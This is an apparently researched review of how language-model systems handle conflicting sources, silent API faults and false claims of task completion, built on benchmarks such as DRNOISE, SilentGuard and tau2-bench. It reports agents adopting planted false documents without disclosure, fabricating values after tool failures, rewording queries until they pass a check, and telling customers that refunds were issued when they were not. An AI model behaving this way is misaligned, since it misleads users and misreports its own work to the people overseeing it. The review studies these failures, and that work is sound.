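The reason sources disagree can be hard to identify. Cattan and colleagues asked trained annotators to label 458 questions by the type of conflict, if any, in their search results. The annotators found no conflict for 161 questions, differing opinions for 115, compatible but different answers for 115, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for five. The researchers had picked questions likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions don't describe ordinary searches. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of five models at this task, identified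 the right category for 65.3% of the questions.

### When the documents don't settle the question

When the documents give no good reason to prefer either version, the model should abstain or state what is missing. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text *sufficient* if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. Contradictory or incomplete text can fail this test. For example, if a passage mentions only that Ali lives in Paris, it doesn't establish his country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A sentence about him taking a train from Paris to Marseille would settle it.

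A single false document can be sufficient, because sufficiency only requires that the text support a definite answer. Software can therefore check sufficiency without knowing the right answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. But the check can't detect a false document that nothing else in the retrieved text contradicts.

Retrieval can also make models less willing to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Always abstaining when the retrieved text is insufficient would be too strict, because the models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, often by filling gaps with what they learned in training. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the model's confidence with a label for whether the text was sufficient. In some settings,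 this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. The models are now old, and the gain disappeared for one weak model on a hard dataset.

### Weighing two sources

Suppose the museum's website is right about opening days 90% of the time and the blog 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, and "open" and "closed" were equally likely before anyone looked. The website is right and the blog wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The reverse has probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. If they disagree, the website is therefore right with probability

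0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79.

If both sources had listed Monday hours, the answer "open" would be right with probability 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03) = 0.95. So the same confidently worded answer has a 5% chance of being wrong when the sources agree and a 21% chance when they disagree, and the reader never sees the disagreement.

If an events site reposts the blog's entry, the probability should stay at 0.79, because the repost adds no information. A system that counts it as a third independent source would compare 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 with 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 and get 0.62. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only above 75%, so this mistake would make the model abstain when it should answer. A second repost, counted the same way, would lower the figure to 0.41, and the system would switch to the blog's answer.

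The model's training can act as another source. If the model recalls that the museum closes on Mondays, and such memories are right 80% of the time, the probability that the website is right falls to 0.49. But the model may have learned this from the same blog, in which case its memory, like the repost, is not independent evidence. Real systems rarely have data on how reliable each source is or which sources copied from each other, so they have to estimate both.

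### What a single accuracy score hides

Over 100 questions like this one, the two sources would agree on 66, with 63 right answers and three wrong ones. They would disagree on 34, and the website would be right on 27 of those. A system that always follows the website gets 90 answers right. If it also reports every disagreement, it still gets 90 right, but silent failures fall from ten to three. Accuracy doesn't measure this difference. The warnings have a recall of 70%, since they cover seven of the ten errors, and a precision of 21%, since only seven of the 34 warnings accompany wrong answers.

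Cattan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on included the right answer in 90.8% of the cases that had one, and that the search results supported 96.2% of its factual sentences. But only 68.3% of its responses handled the conflict in a way that suited its cause. On questions with differing opinions, only 36.2% did, and the model often failed because it presented only one view or strongly favoured one.

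When sources disagree, evaluators need a strict definition of a correct response. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions paired with documents that include false and irrelevant ones. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false ones. For example, a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth may need both 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, but not 1998, which comes from a false document. If false answers were allowed, a model could score well by listing every answer in the documents. Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6% and GPT-4o-mini 25% when they read all the documents together.

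Disclosure needs its own measure, because ordinary factuality scores may accept a claim if any document supports it. Both "open on Mondays" and "closed on Mondays" would then get full marks. ConflictScore instead splits a response into single claims and compares each with every document. Its main measure is the share of claims that at least one document supports and another contradicts. A second measure averages

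contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

over all claims. Lower is better for both. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so a sentence that gives both versions of the Monday hours counts as free of conflict.

On 2,293 test cases, the underlying check found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of its flags were correct. The score can still penalise good attribution. If a response gives the website's hours in one sentence and the blog's in the next, the software may treat each sentence as a one-sided claim.

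*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) measures attribution directly by having a model judge whether a reader could tell which claims came from the document and which from the tested model's own knowledge. Citations alone do not count as attribution. Testers measure sensitivity to source quality, order or repetition by changing only that feature and counting how often the answer changes.

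*ConflictRAG* (2026) combines four measures into one score: correctness (35%), conflict detection (25%), appropriate resolution (25%) and fidelity to sources (15%). Good answers can still hide poor disclosure in a combined score, and *ConflictRAG* acknowledges that its score favours systems with a separate conflict-handling step.

### Disclosing a conflict with training

Luo and colleagues also tested whether five current models disclose a conflict between a document and the answer they would give without it. They selected 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without documents. Another model then wrote convincing documents supporting wrong answers. For a man with a stab wound and signs of pressure around the heart, one document recommends draining the space around the lungs instead of the sac around the heart.

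On multiple-choice versions of such questions, the models usually adopted the document's wrong answer. Across these questions and two older benchmarks, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. In the most common failure, *silent adoption*, the model followed the document without mentioning the conflict. In *flagged adoption*, it mentioned the conflict but still gave the document's answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. Chat interfaces often hide that reasoning, so users may not see the warning.

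The models also received practical tasks, such as expanding personal study notes or updating an emergency department's protocol with the false document. They flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to catch on their own. They flagged conflicts about as often for the study notes as for the hospital protocol. GPT-5.4 usually completed the task and corrected the claim more often than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse.

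The models under test rated how plausible the documents were, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the responses. Experts might have judged both differently. The models also sometimes reported a conflict when the document supported the right answer, so a high disclosure rate can include false alarms.

### Source, order and repetition

When documents disagree, models respond to who wrote them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, so that training could not favour either fact. They measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added source names. For example, if a model gives a date a 50% probability without names, and 65% when that date comes from a government agency and the conflicting date from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.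 Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users.

Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the models' preference for the more credible one. The models behaved somewhat like a system that counts reposts as independent evidence. Most also chose an answer even though nothing in the prompt settled the question and "Can't be answered" was an option. When the prompt didn't name the sources, the average probability of abstaining ranged from 0.2% for two OLMo-2 models to 59.4% for Qwen2.5 32B.

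The order of documents often affects a model's answer, though it should not. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six models on biomedical questions with one correct and one incorrect document. All six were more accurate when the correct document came first, by 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.3 for Phi-4. Swapping the two documents changed 18.6% of answers on average. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found the same bias towards the first document in summaries of several news articles. According to *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), the bias towards the first piece of evidence appears in the model's internal activations before it generates any words.

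The strength of the order effect depends on the model and the wording. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that, in Gemma 4, presenting a source as an official guideline or a fresh update had about four times the effect of its position. The advantage of coming first varied at least fivefold with surface wording. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that GPT-4o often favored the last source. No model in that test consistently favored the more reliable source, and order explained only part of the errors.

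### Agents that search the web

An agent chooses its own searches and decides when to stop, so it can miss a conflict by stopping too early. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks, such as finding the supplier that had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent can work out the answer from certificates and delivery records in two separate ways, but no single document names the supplier. Each task also has a second version, in which the testers add one ordinary-looking document that directly states a wrong answer.

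| Model | Right without the false document | Right with it | Previously right answers that became the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |

The GPT-5.4 agent found both the false document and at least one true record in each of the 100 tasks. But its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of tasks in which it found a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. In some cases, the agent read records that refuted the false document but still gave that document's answer.

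*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of early stopping. Suppose an agent needs m more searches to refute a false claim and stops before each one with probability s. It gives the false answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ, even if it would always use the refutation correctly after finding it. With a 20% chance of stopping before each of five remaining searches, the probability of a false answer is 67%. A larger search budget doesn't help if the agent stops before using it.

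These tasks are a deliberately hard case because the false answer is easier to find than the true one. When the testers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. Cattan and colleagues found only five cases of misinformation among their 458 questions, perhaps because search engines rank unreliable pages lower.

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents report conflicts they have noticed. They chose questions on which a model confidently held a wrong belief, then let it search. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 answered 55.2% of these questions correctly. It scored 90%, on a measure that combines precision and recall, at recognising a conflict or gap in its knowledge while it worked, but none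 of its wrong final answers acknowledged any uncertainty. Across agents and benchmarks, higher accuracy went with less disclosure of uncertainty in wrong answers. Some of these results rest on very few cases, such as 11 questions for Claude Code on the GAIA benchmark.

A user's request can also conflict with the data an agent retrieves. *KC-Bench* (2026) covers such conflicts, false premises, and stale or inconsistent sources, and specifies the safe behaviour for each.

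### Prompts that ask for caution

Telling a model to be careful often improves one measure but does little for another. Liu and colleagues asked models to write three-paragraph reports based on contradictory documents. With GPT-5.4-Mini, an instruction to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered the share of conflicting claims from 51.3% to 50.4%, and more detailed rules lowered it to 50.2%. With Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%. The score doesn't handle attributed claims well, so it may hide part of the benefit.

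Sun and colleagues added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. The table shows its effect on MoNaCo, a benchmark of questions that require many documents.

| Agent | Wrong answers that acknowledged uncertainty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1% → 23.2% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3% → 3.7% |
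| Qwen-Agent (Qwen3.5-9B) | 16.7% → 44.9% | 26.9% → 25.9% |

For GPT-5, this means that wrong answers without a warning fell from roughly 69 to 30 per 100 questions, while right answers fell by about seven. That is a good trade where silent errors do serious harm. But the measure covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many right answers also came with a warning. If most did, users would learn little from the warnings. The grading is also uncertain, since the model that judged the final answers agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 72% of a sample.

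On *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two versions that told the model to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised the score to 67 and 64. Those two versions were written with knowledge of the trap, but an operator usually doesn't know in advance what form a false document will take. Longer reasoning may reduce the effect of document order, since *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more explicit reasoning reduced position bias.

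### A separate step for detecting conflicts

Cattan and colleagues tested a two-step method in which the model first names the type of conflict and then writes its answer with that label in the prompt. To estimate the method's upper limit, they also tested the model with the annotators' label. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning responded appropriately.

| Type of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Two steps | Annotators' label given |
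|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Compatible but different answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Differing opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from questions on which opinions differed, where the rate doubled. The small loss on questions without a conflict suggests that the step sometimes introduces unwarranted doubt. Across six model configurations, the two-step method improved appropriate responses by an average of 9 points, while providing the annotators' label improved them by 24, which means that much of the remaining problem is identifying the type of conflict.

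Detected conflicts can also serve as feedback. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, checked their explanations with ConflictScore, and asked them to answer again using the conflicts found. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only asked it to pay attention to the evidence. Among questions with a detected conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. GPT-4.1-mini gained only about one point. In one case, a model abandoned a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore because several authoritative-looking pages supported the wrong one.

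Wang and colleagues gave each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies defend or revise their answers over up to three rounds, and another call combines the results. This keeps a valid answer supported by only one document from losing to an answer supported by three. On RAMDocs, the method raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 32.6% to 34.4% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 20.6% to 26.4%. With five documents and three rounds, it can take 18 model calls instead of one. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a related method for Chinese and English documents. The method did better than a single call on documents written from templates but worse on more natural text, because it often failed to extract the relevant claims.

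### Labels for provenance

A system can also label each document with its publisher, date and type. Models react to such labels, but their reactions don't reliably follow the quality of the evidence. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 switched from a right answer to the false one in 84.0% of cases when the false document was presented as a trade publication's review, 82.7% when it was presented as an official audit report, and 54.3% when it was presented as an anonymous, hedged forum post. In a small test by Liu and colleagues, accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19% when a model rated the trustworthiness of each document before answering again.

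Gemma 4's strong response to official-sounding wording also creates a risk, because anyone can call a web page an official guideline. A label is safer if the retrieval software assigns it from records about the publisher instead of copying it from the page.

Labelling sources with their publishers' names doesn't stop a model from giving a claim more weight when it is copied. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned models to cut this repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources. Retrieval software could also group copies before the model reads them. In the museum example, that would raise the website's probability from 0.62 back to 0.79, provided the software recognised the events site's entry as a copy even after somebody had reworded it.

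## Wrong data from tools that report success

A tool usually returns one answer, so an agent can't compare versions as it can when two retrieved documents disagree. Suppose an agent queries a catalogue of tissue samples for the number of liver samples from patients over 60. It sends the request through an *API*, an interface that lets one program query another. The agent takes the filter names from the API's documentation, which gives a slightly wrong name for the age filter. The API ignores the unrecognized filter, counts all the liver samples and returns 120 with status code 200, the standard web code for success. The agent reports 120, but the right number is 30.

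This is a *silent tool fault*, a tool response that reports success but does not answer the request. The model copied the number correctly, and ten attempts with the same query would all give 120, so repeated sampling offers little help.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports real cases from a commercial people-search service. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people when the request gave the range as "51,200", the format the service expects. With "51-200" it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. Writing "vice_president" instead of the service's term, "vp", returned zero. All of these replies had status code 200. A careful reader might question the zero, but 160,884 looks like an ordinary result.

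### How often APIs ignore part of a request

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs. Each API received an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query, and two or three queries with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count. The table shows five of these ten.

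| API | Count returned | Right count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (bioactive molecules) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI Gene | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| GBIF (species records) | 31,660 | 11,681 | 3 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 2 |

The other five APIs rejected wrong names with an error. Three APIs dropped a filter when its value contained a typo, such as an invalid date. Of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test for page limits, six returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. In all, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault. The researchers chose the mistakes, so this figure doesn't show how often agents encounter these faults in ordinary use.

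Li and colleagues studied what predicts a silent fault. Many APIs publish a *schema*, a machine-readable list of their parameters. It may state the permitted values in a form that software can enforce, or only describe them in a sentence. The researchers sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. Where the schema contained an enforceable rule, all 111 invalid requests produced an error. Where the rule existed only in prose, 44 of 61 failed silently. All requests passed through Monid, a company that provides access to many APIs and employs the researchers. Monid's software checks requests against the schemas, so the 111 errors are partly due to its checks rather than the vendors' own. Only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions had an enforceable rule.

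The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary search tasks. When the documentation gave only examples of the accepted terms, the models used a wrong term in all 88 attempts. They detected the resulting fault in 12% of cases but never repaired it. In 41% of cases, they wrongly told the user that no matching records existed. Adding the full list of accepted terms to the schema reduced the failures to 0 of 89 attempts.

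### Checking a count against other counts

An operator often can't change somebody else's API, so Dip and colleagues' SilentGuard method has the harness test each result by sending more queries to the same API. For example, every liver sample comes from a patient who is either over 60 or not, so the counts for those two groups must add up to the total.

| What the API does | Over 60 | Not over 60 | Sum | All liver samples |
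|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the filter correctly | 30 | 90 | 120 | 120 |
| Ignores the filter | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 |
| Caps every count at 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Reads "over 60" as "60 or over" | 33 | 87 | 120 | 120 |

In general, if C is one condition, R is the rest of the query and N is the count the API returns, then

N(R and C) + N(R and not C) = N(R).

The harness checks this *count identity* for every condition, using two extra queries each time. The check needs no ground truth because it only compares the API's counts with each other. For the same reason, it can't detect the fault in the last row, where the wrong counts still add up.

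The harness can also reject a correct answer when it checks the identity. If ten of the 120 samples have no recorded age, a working API might return 30 and 80, which add up to 110, and the harness would withhold the correct count of 30. Totals that change between queries cause the same problem. The identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but that is a small sample.

When a request returns a list of records, SilentGuard also tests whether every record meets the filter. If the API publishes its parameters, the harness rejects any request that uses an unpublished name. It can also change a filter's value and test whether the count changes. This *value-swap check* caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the survey.

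When a result fails one of these exact checks, the harness repeats the request once. If the new result also fails, the harness removes the number before the model sees the reply. The agent can try another query, but the harness accepts only a count that has passed the check. After rejecting two unverified counts, it reports that the count cannot be determined. For tools that allow no exact check, the harness uses rules learned from earlier normal responses and only adds a warning, because these rules can be wrong.

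### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentOrchBench, to find out which part of this procedure matters. In each of its 36 counting tasks, the agent must find how many of 400 invented catalogue records meet two or three conditions. The catalogue returns only a count, so the agent can't inspect the records. In the faulty runs, the server applies one of six faults to every call, and repeating a call returns the same wrong number. The table shows averages for seven open models. In most of the remaining faulty runs, the agent answered that it could not determine the count.

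| Method | Wrong, with a fault | Right, with a fault | Right, without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Prompt urging caution and permitting abstention | 73.3% | 16.4% | 86.1% |
| Warning that the count failed the check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| The same warning plus the cautious prompt | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

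Permission to abstain had almost no effect by itself, and evidence of a fault had little. Together they cut the wrong-answer rate to 18.2%, but it ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the harness withheld the number, no model's wrong-answer rate exceeded 4%.

A second comparison had a language model judge each result. When the judge could not see the check's extra queries, 70.8% of answers were still wrong, even with the results it distrusted blocked. When it saw the queries but only gave advice, 71.2% were wrong. When it saw the queries and the results it distrusted were blocked, 6.1% were wrong.

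The judge that saw the queries flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, so the agents usually received the advice. In 77.4% of flagged runs, they reported the suspect count anyway. But after a warning from the harness, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Those answers are not entirely silent failures, because the reader gets some sign of trouble. This resembles the behavior of the reasoning models that noted missing information and then gave a definite answer.

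Hiding the rejected count also matters. In one variant, the harness accepted only verified counts but left the rejected count visible. Agents often changed the query until one passed the check, then reported that query's count. This left 8.8% of answers wrong on average, and 24.8% for the worst model.

Dip and colleagues also tested three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The table shows wrong answers in runs with a fault.

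| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission | Model runs the check itself | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 6.9% | 1.4% |

Sol made the most errors without a guard but responded best to a warning. When the three models ran the check themselves, they seemed to avoid the problem in runs with a fault, but their accuracy in runs without one fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they refused most questions. With SilentGuard, accuracy in runs without a fault was 98.1%. These runs took place on an internal platform at the biotechnology company Genentech, which does not allow the researchers to release the logs.

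### The cost of abstaining

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by declining to answer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often tools fail, so Dip and colleagues combined the faulty and normal runs in different proportions. With faults in 25% of tasks, agents without SilentGuard answered 90% of tasks and got 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they answered 67% and got 3.3% wrong. Per 100 tasks, that is about 68 right and 22 wrong answers without SilentGuard, and 64 right and two wrong with it. Giving up four right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones is worthwhile in most settings. If faults were rarer, SilentGuard would have fewer errors to prevent, but its checks would still take time on every query.

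These figures apply to faults that the count identity was known to detect. The researchers therefore wrote six new fault types after finalizing the method, and ran the harness on 216 tasks without a model. Wrong counts fell only from 132 to 53, and correct counts fell from 84 to 41. SilentGuard never released a wrong count when its check failed, but the check did not detect some faults. One fault matched word stems instead of whole words, and all 32 of its wrong counts passed.

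The harness can instead repair the count by calculating it another way. On the original faults, this gave 57.3% right answers and 3.0% wrong ones, far better than abstaining. On the new faults, the harness released 102 wrong counts, 49 of which were repairs it had marked as verified. Repair is therefore a better choice only for faults the operator already understands.

The checks need extra API queries, an average of 5.2 for each filtered query on AgentOrchBench, but no extra calls to a judge model. Faulty runs took an average of 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used nearly three times as many tokens, because the agent took more turns. Stopping at the first failed condition cuts the extra queries to 2.3 for faulty results without missing any more faults, but a good result still has to pass every test.

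### Wrong documentation for real APIs

Dip and colleagues also gave the seven open models tasks on nine real APIs, with one filter name changed in the documentation. Without a guard, 89.8% of answers were wrong and 3.5% were right. With SilentGuard, 21.3% were wrong and 69.5% were right, so here the agents did recover. Checking names against the API's published parameters did just as well alone, with 21.0% wrong, and the count identity contributed nothing. The name check turned the silent fault into an error that listed the permitted names, so the agents could correct their requests.

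Most of the remaining errors came from four APIs that expect filters inside a search string, where the harness could not check the filter names. NCBI Gene still had 57% wrong answers, while iNaturalist had none. The GPT-5.6 models' rate of wrong answers fell from 57.8% to 8.9%.

Recovery also depended on the kind of mistake. In a separate test, the documentation gave the right name for iNaturalist's date filter but the wrong date format. With the parameter check alone, every answer was wrong. The full method, which includes the value-swap check, reduced the share of wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were right, because the agents detected that the filter had failed but couldn't work out how to fix it.

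### Open errors and silent faults

Other researchers have tested agents by *fault injection*, making a working tool fail on purpose. They agree that agents handle open errors much better than silent faults. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks in which a chosen tool fails openly or silently, either once or on every call. Nine models recovered from silent faults 37 percentage points less often than from open errors, even though the prompt warned them that tools might fail. Larger models may not close this gap quickly. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size went with an 18-point gain in task success when tools worked, but only a 5-point gain in recovery.

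In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials that measured whether agents noticed a failure separately from whether they recovered from it. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of cases and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases in which the call had worked. The agents that Li and colleagues tested detected far fewer faults, perhaps because an empty or oversized search result doesn't contradict anything else in the conversation.

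*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the tool never returns a usable value. With a typical deployment prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash never gave a dishonest answer when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, mostly because the model invented a value or passed on the unusable one.

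Missing data can be harder to spot than unusable data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with different injected faults, in 2,100 faulty runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access to a file. One agent read half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agents seldom repeated the faulty call. Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that compares answers with tool outputs. On partial data, it reduced the rate of confident wrong answers only to 32.1%, because the sum of the received rows is correct for those rows and the monitor usually ran only after an error.

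### When a prompt helps

The studies seem to disagree about whether a prompt can solve the problem, and much of that disagreement comes from differences in the information available to the model.

| Study | Instruction | What the tool returned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | State "OK" or "FAILED" before answering | Errors and visibly unusable data | Dishonest answers: 14.1% → 0.9% |
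| Kaynar and colleagues | Report missing data and never invent values | "Permission denied" | Invented answers: 15% → 6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | The same | Partial data | Invented answers: 38% → 40% |
| Kraishan | Check each result | Plausible wrong values | Faults noticed: 60.6% → 59.6% |
| Dip and colleagues | Be cautious and abstain if unsure | Plausible wrong counts | Wrong answers: 74.0% → 73.3% |

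An instruction helps when the reply contains a sign of the fault that the model would otherwise miss, but it does little when the reply looks normal. The status line tested by Sethi and colleagues is still attractive because ordinary code can read it. But every tool call in their test failed, so it did not measure how often the line would make a model reject good data.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports a partial exception. It tested 14 models with corrupted results from web searches, code and other models. Prompts to verify results reduced the use of corrupted content from all three tools. The models could often answer the test questions correctly without tools, so they had their own answers to compare the results with. They would have no such answer for a count from a private catalogue. Even so, without prompts to verify, the models adopted 68.0% of the corrupted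 web results. Like the agents on AgentOrchBench, they sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning and then passed it on with no warning.

This may also explain why two studies differ on whether reasoning helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that invented answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents had to act without writing out their reasoning. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed 9.3 points fewer faults than ordinary models from the same families. But Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, so a model that questioned a value in hidden reasoning and then continued would count as having missed it. Kaynar and colleagues also compared each model with itself, while the models in two of Kraishan's three pairs had different training.

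### Warnings and retries

Warnings had little effect on AgentOrchBench but worked well in *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026). The software in that paper learns rules from normal tool responses, for example that a price is always positive, and adds a warning when a result breaks one. On difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the warnings raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. When Dip and colleagues used the same method on AgentOrchBench, 72.2% of answers were still wrong. The learned rules flagged only 3.5% of the faulty runs because a wrong count looks like a correct one.

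The warnings also listed alternative tools, and Panthi and Abdelfattah found that the benefit disappeared when they removed that list. Detection was weaker on faults modelled on real incidents. The software caught 83% of those that broke a rule about structured values but only 22% of those hidden in plausible text, or about 46% overall.

*Blind retry*, which sends every call twice and keeps the second result, can work better than either method if the fault is brief. Dip and colleagues measured 60.4% task success with blind retry and 47.6% with SilentGuard on ToolMaze faults that affected only the first call. On AgentOrchBench, where faults persist, blind retry left 74.4% of answers wrong. Retrying is also risky when a call changes something. In ToolMaze, blind retry repeated an average of 2.36 actions such as bookings, payments and messages per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

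## Agents that report success when the work is not done

A customer asks an airline's agent to change a reservation and refund the difference. The agent replies that it has updated the reservation and returned $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database has no record of either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which gives this example, calls it a *false success* when an agent says a task is done but the state of the environment shows that it is not. In an *honest failure*, the agent would have told the customer that it couldn't issue the refund, or handed the case to a human.

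If an agent reports that it could not issue a refund, the customer can call again or ask for a supervisor. If it falsely reports success, the customer has no reason to check until the money fails to arrive. A silent tool fault can cause this false report, but it can also happen when every tool works correctly, because the agent never called the refund tool or called it for the wrong booking.

### False success in customer service

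Advani examined 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The runs came from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark counts a run as a success if the final state of the environment matches the state the task requires. By this measure, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

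Advani classified each failed run by searching the agent's last message for two sets of phrases. The first set contained claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been". The second contained admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. A run counted as a false success if only the first set matched, an honest failure if only the second did, and ambiguous otherwise.

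| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 10% |
| Shop | 895 of 4,029 | 47–48% | 28% | 24% | 10–11% |
| Telephone company | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |

To check the labels, a person read 200 of the failed runs, half labelled as false successes and half as honest failures, and agreed with 91.5% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.86. The labels are still slightly imprecise, because the phrase search doesn't identify which action the agent claimed to have taken. An agent that issued the promised refund but didn't change the seat could also be labelled a false success.

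In the telephone company setting, unlike in the other two, the simulated customer can also act on the environment and check its state. If the agent says a phone is working again, the customer can test it. This may be why false successes were so rare there, but Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis. Only one of the three settings works this way, it produced just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ in other respects.

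The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model: 13% for GPT-5.2, about 30–35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In the runs Advani inspected, Qwen's written reasoning contained arguments that the action should have worked but no check of the environment's state. The model then told the customer that the action had worked.

### Agents that record their own status

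Labels based on wording may partly measure an agent's writing style, so Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where the labels don't depend on wording. AppWorld agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. At the end, they write "success" or "fail" in a status field, and the benchmark's tests check what changed in the apps. The runs used models from around 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so the results don't describe current agents.

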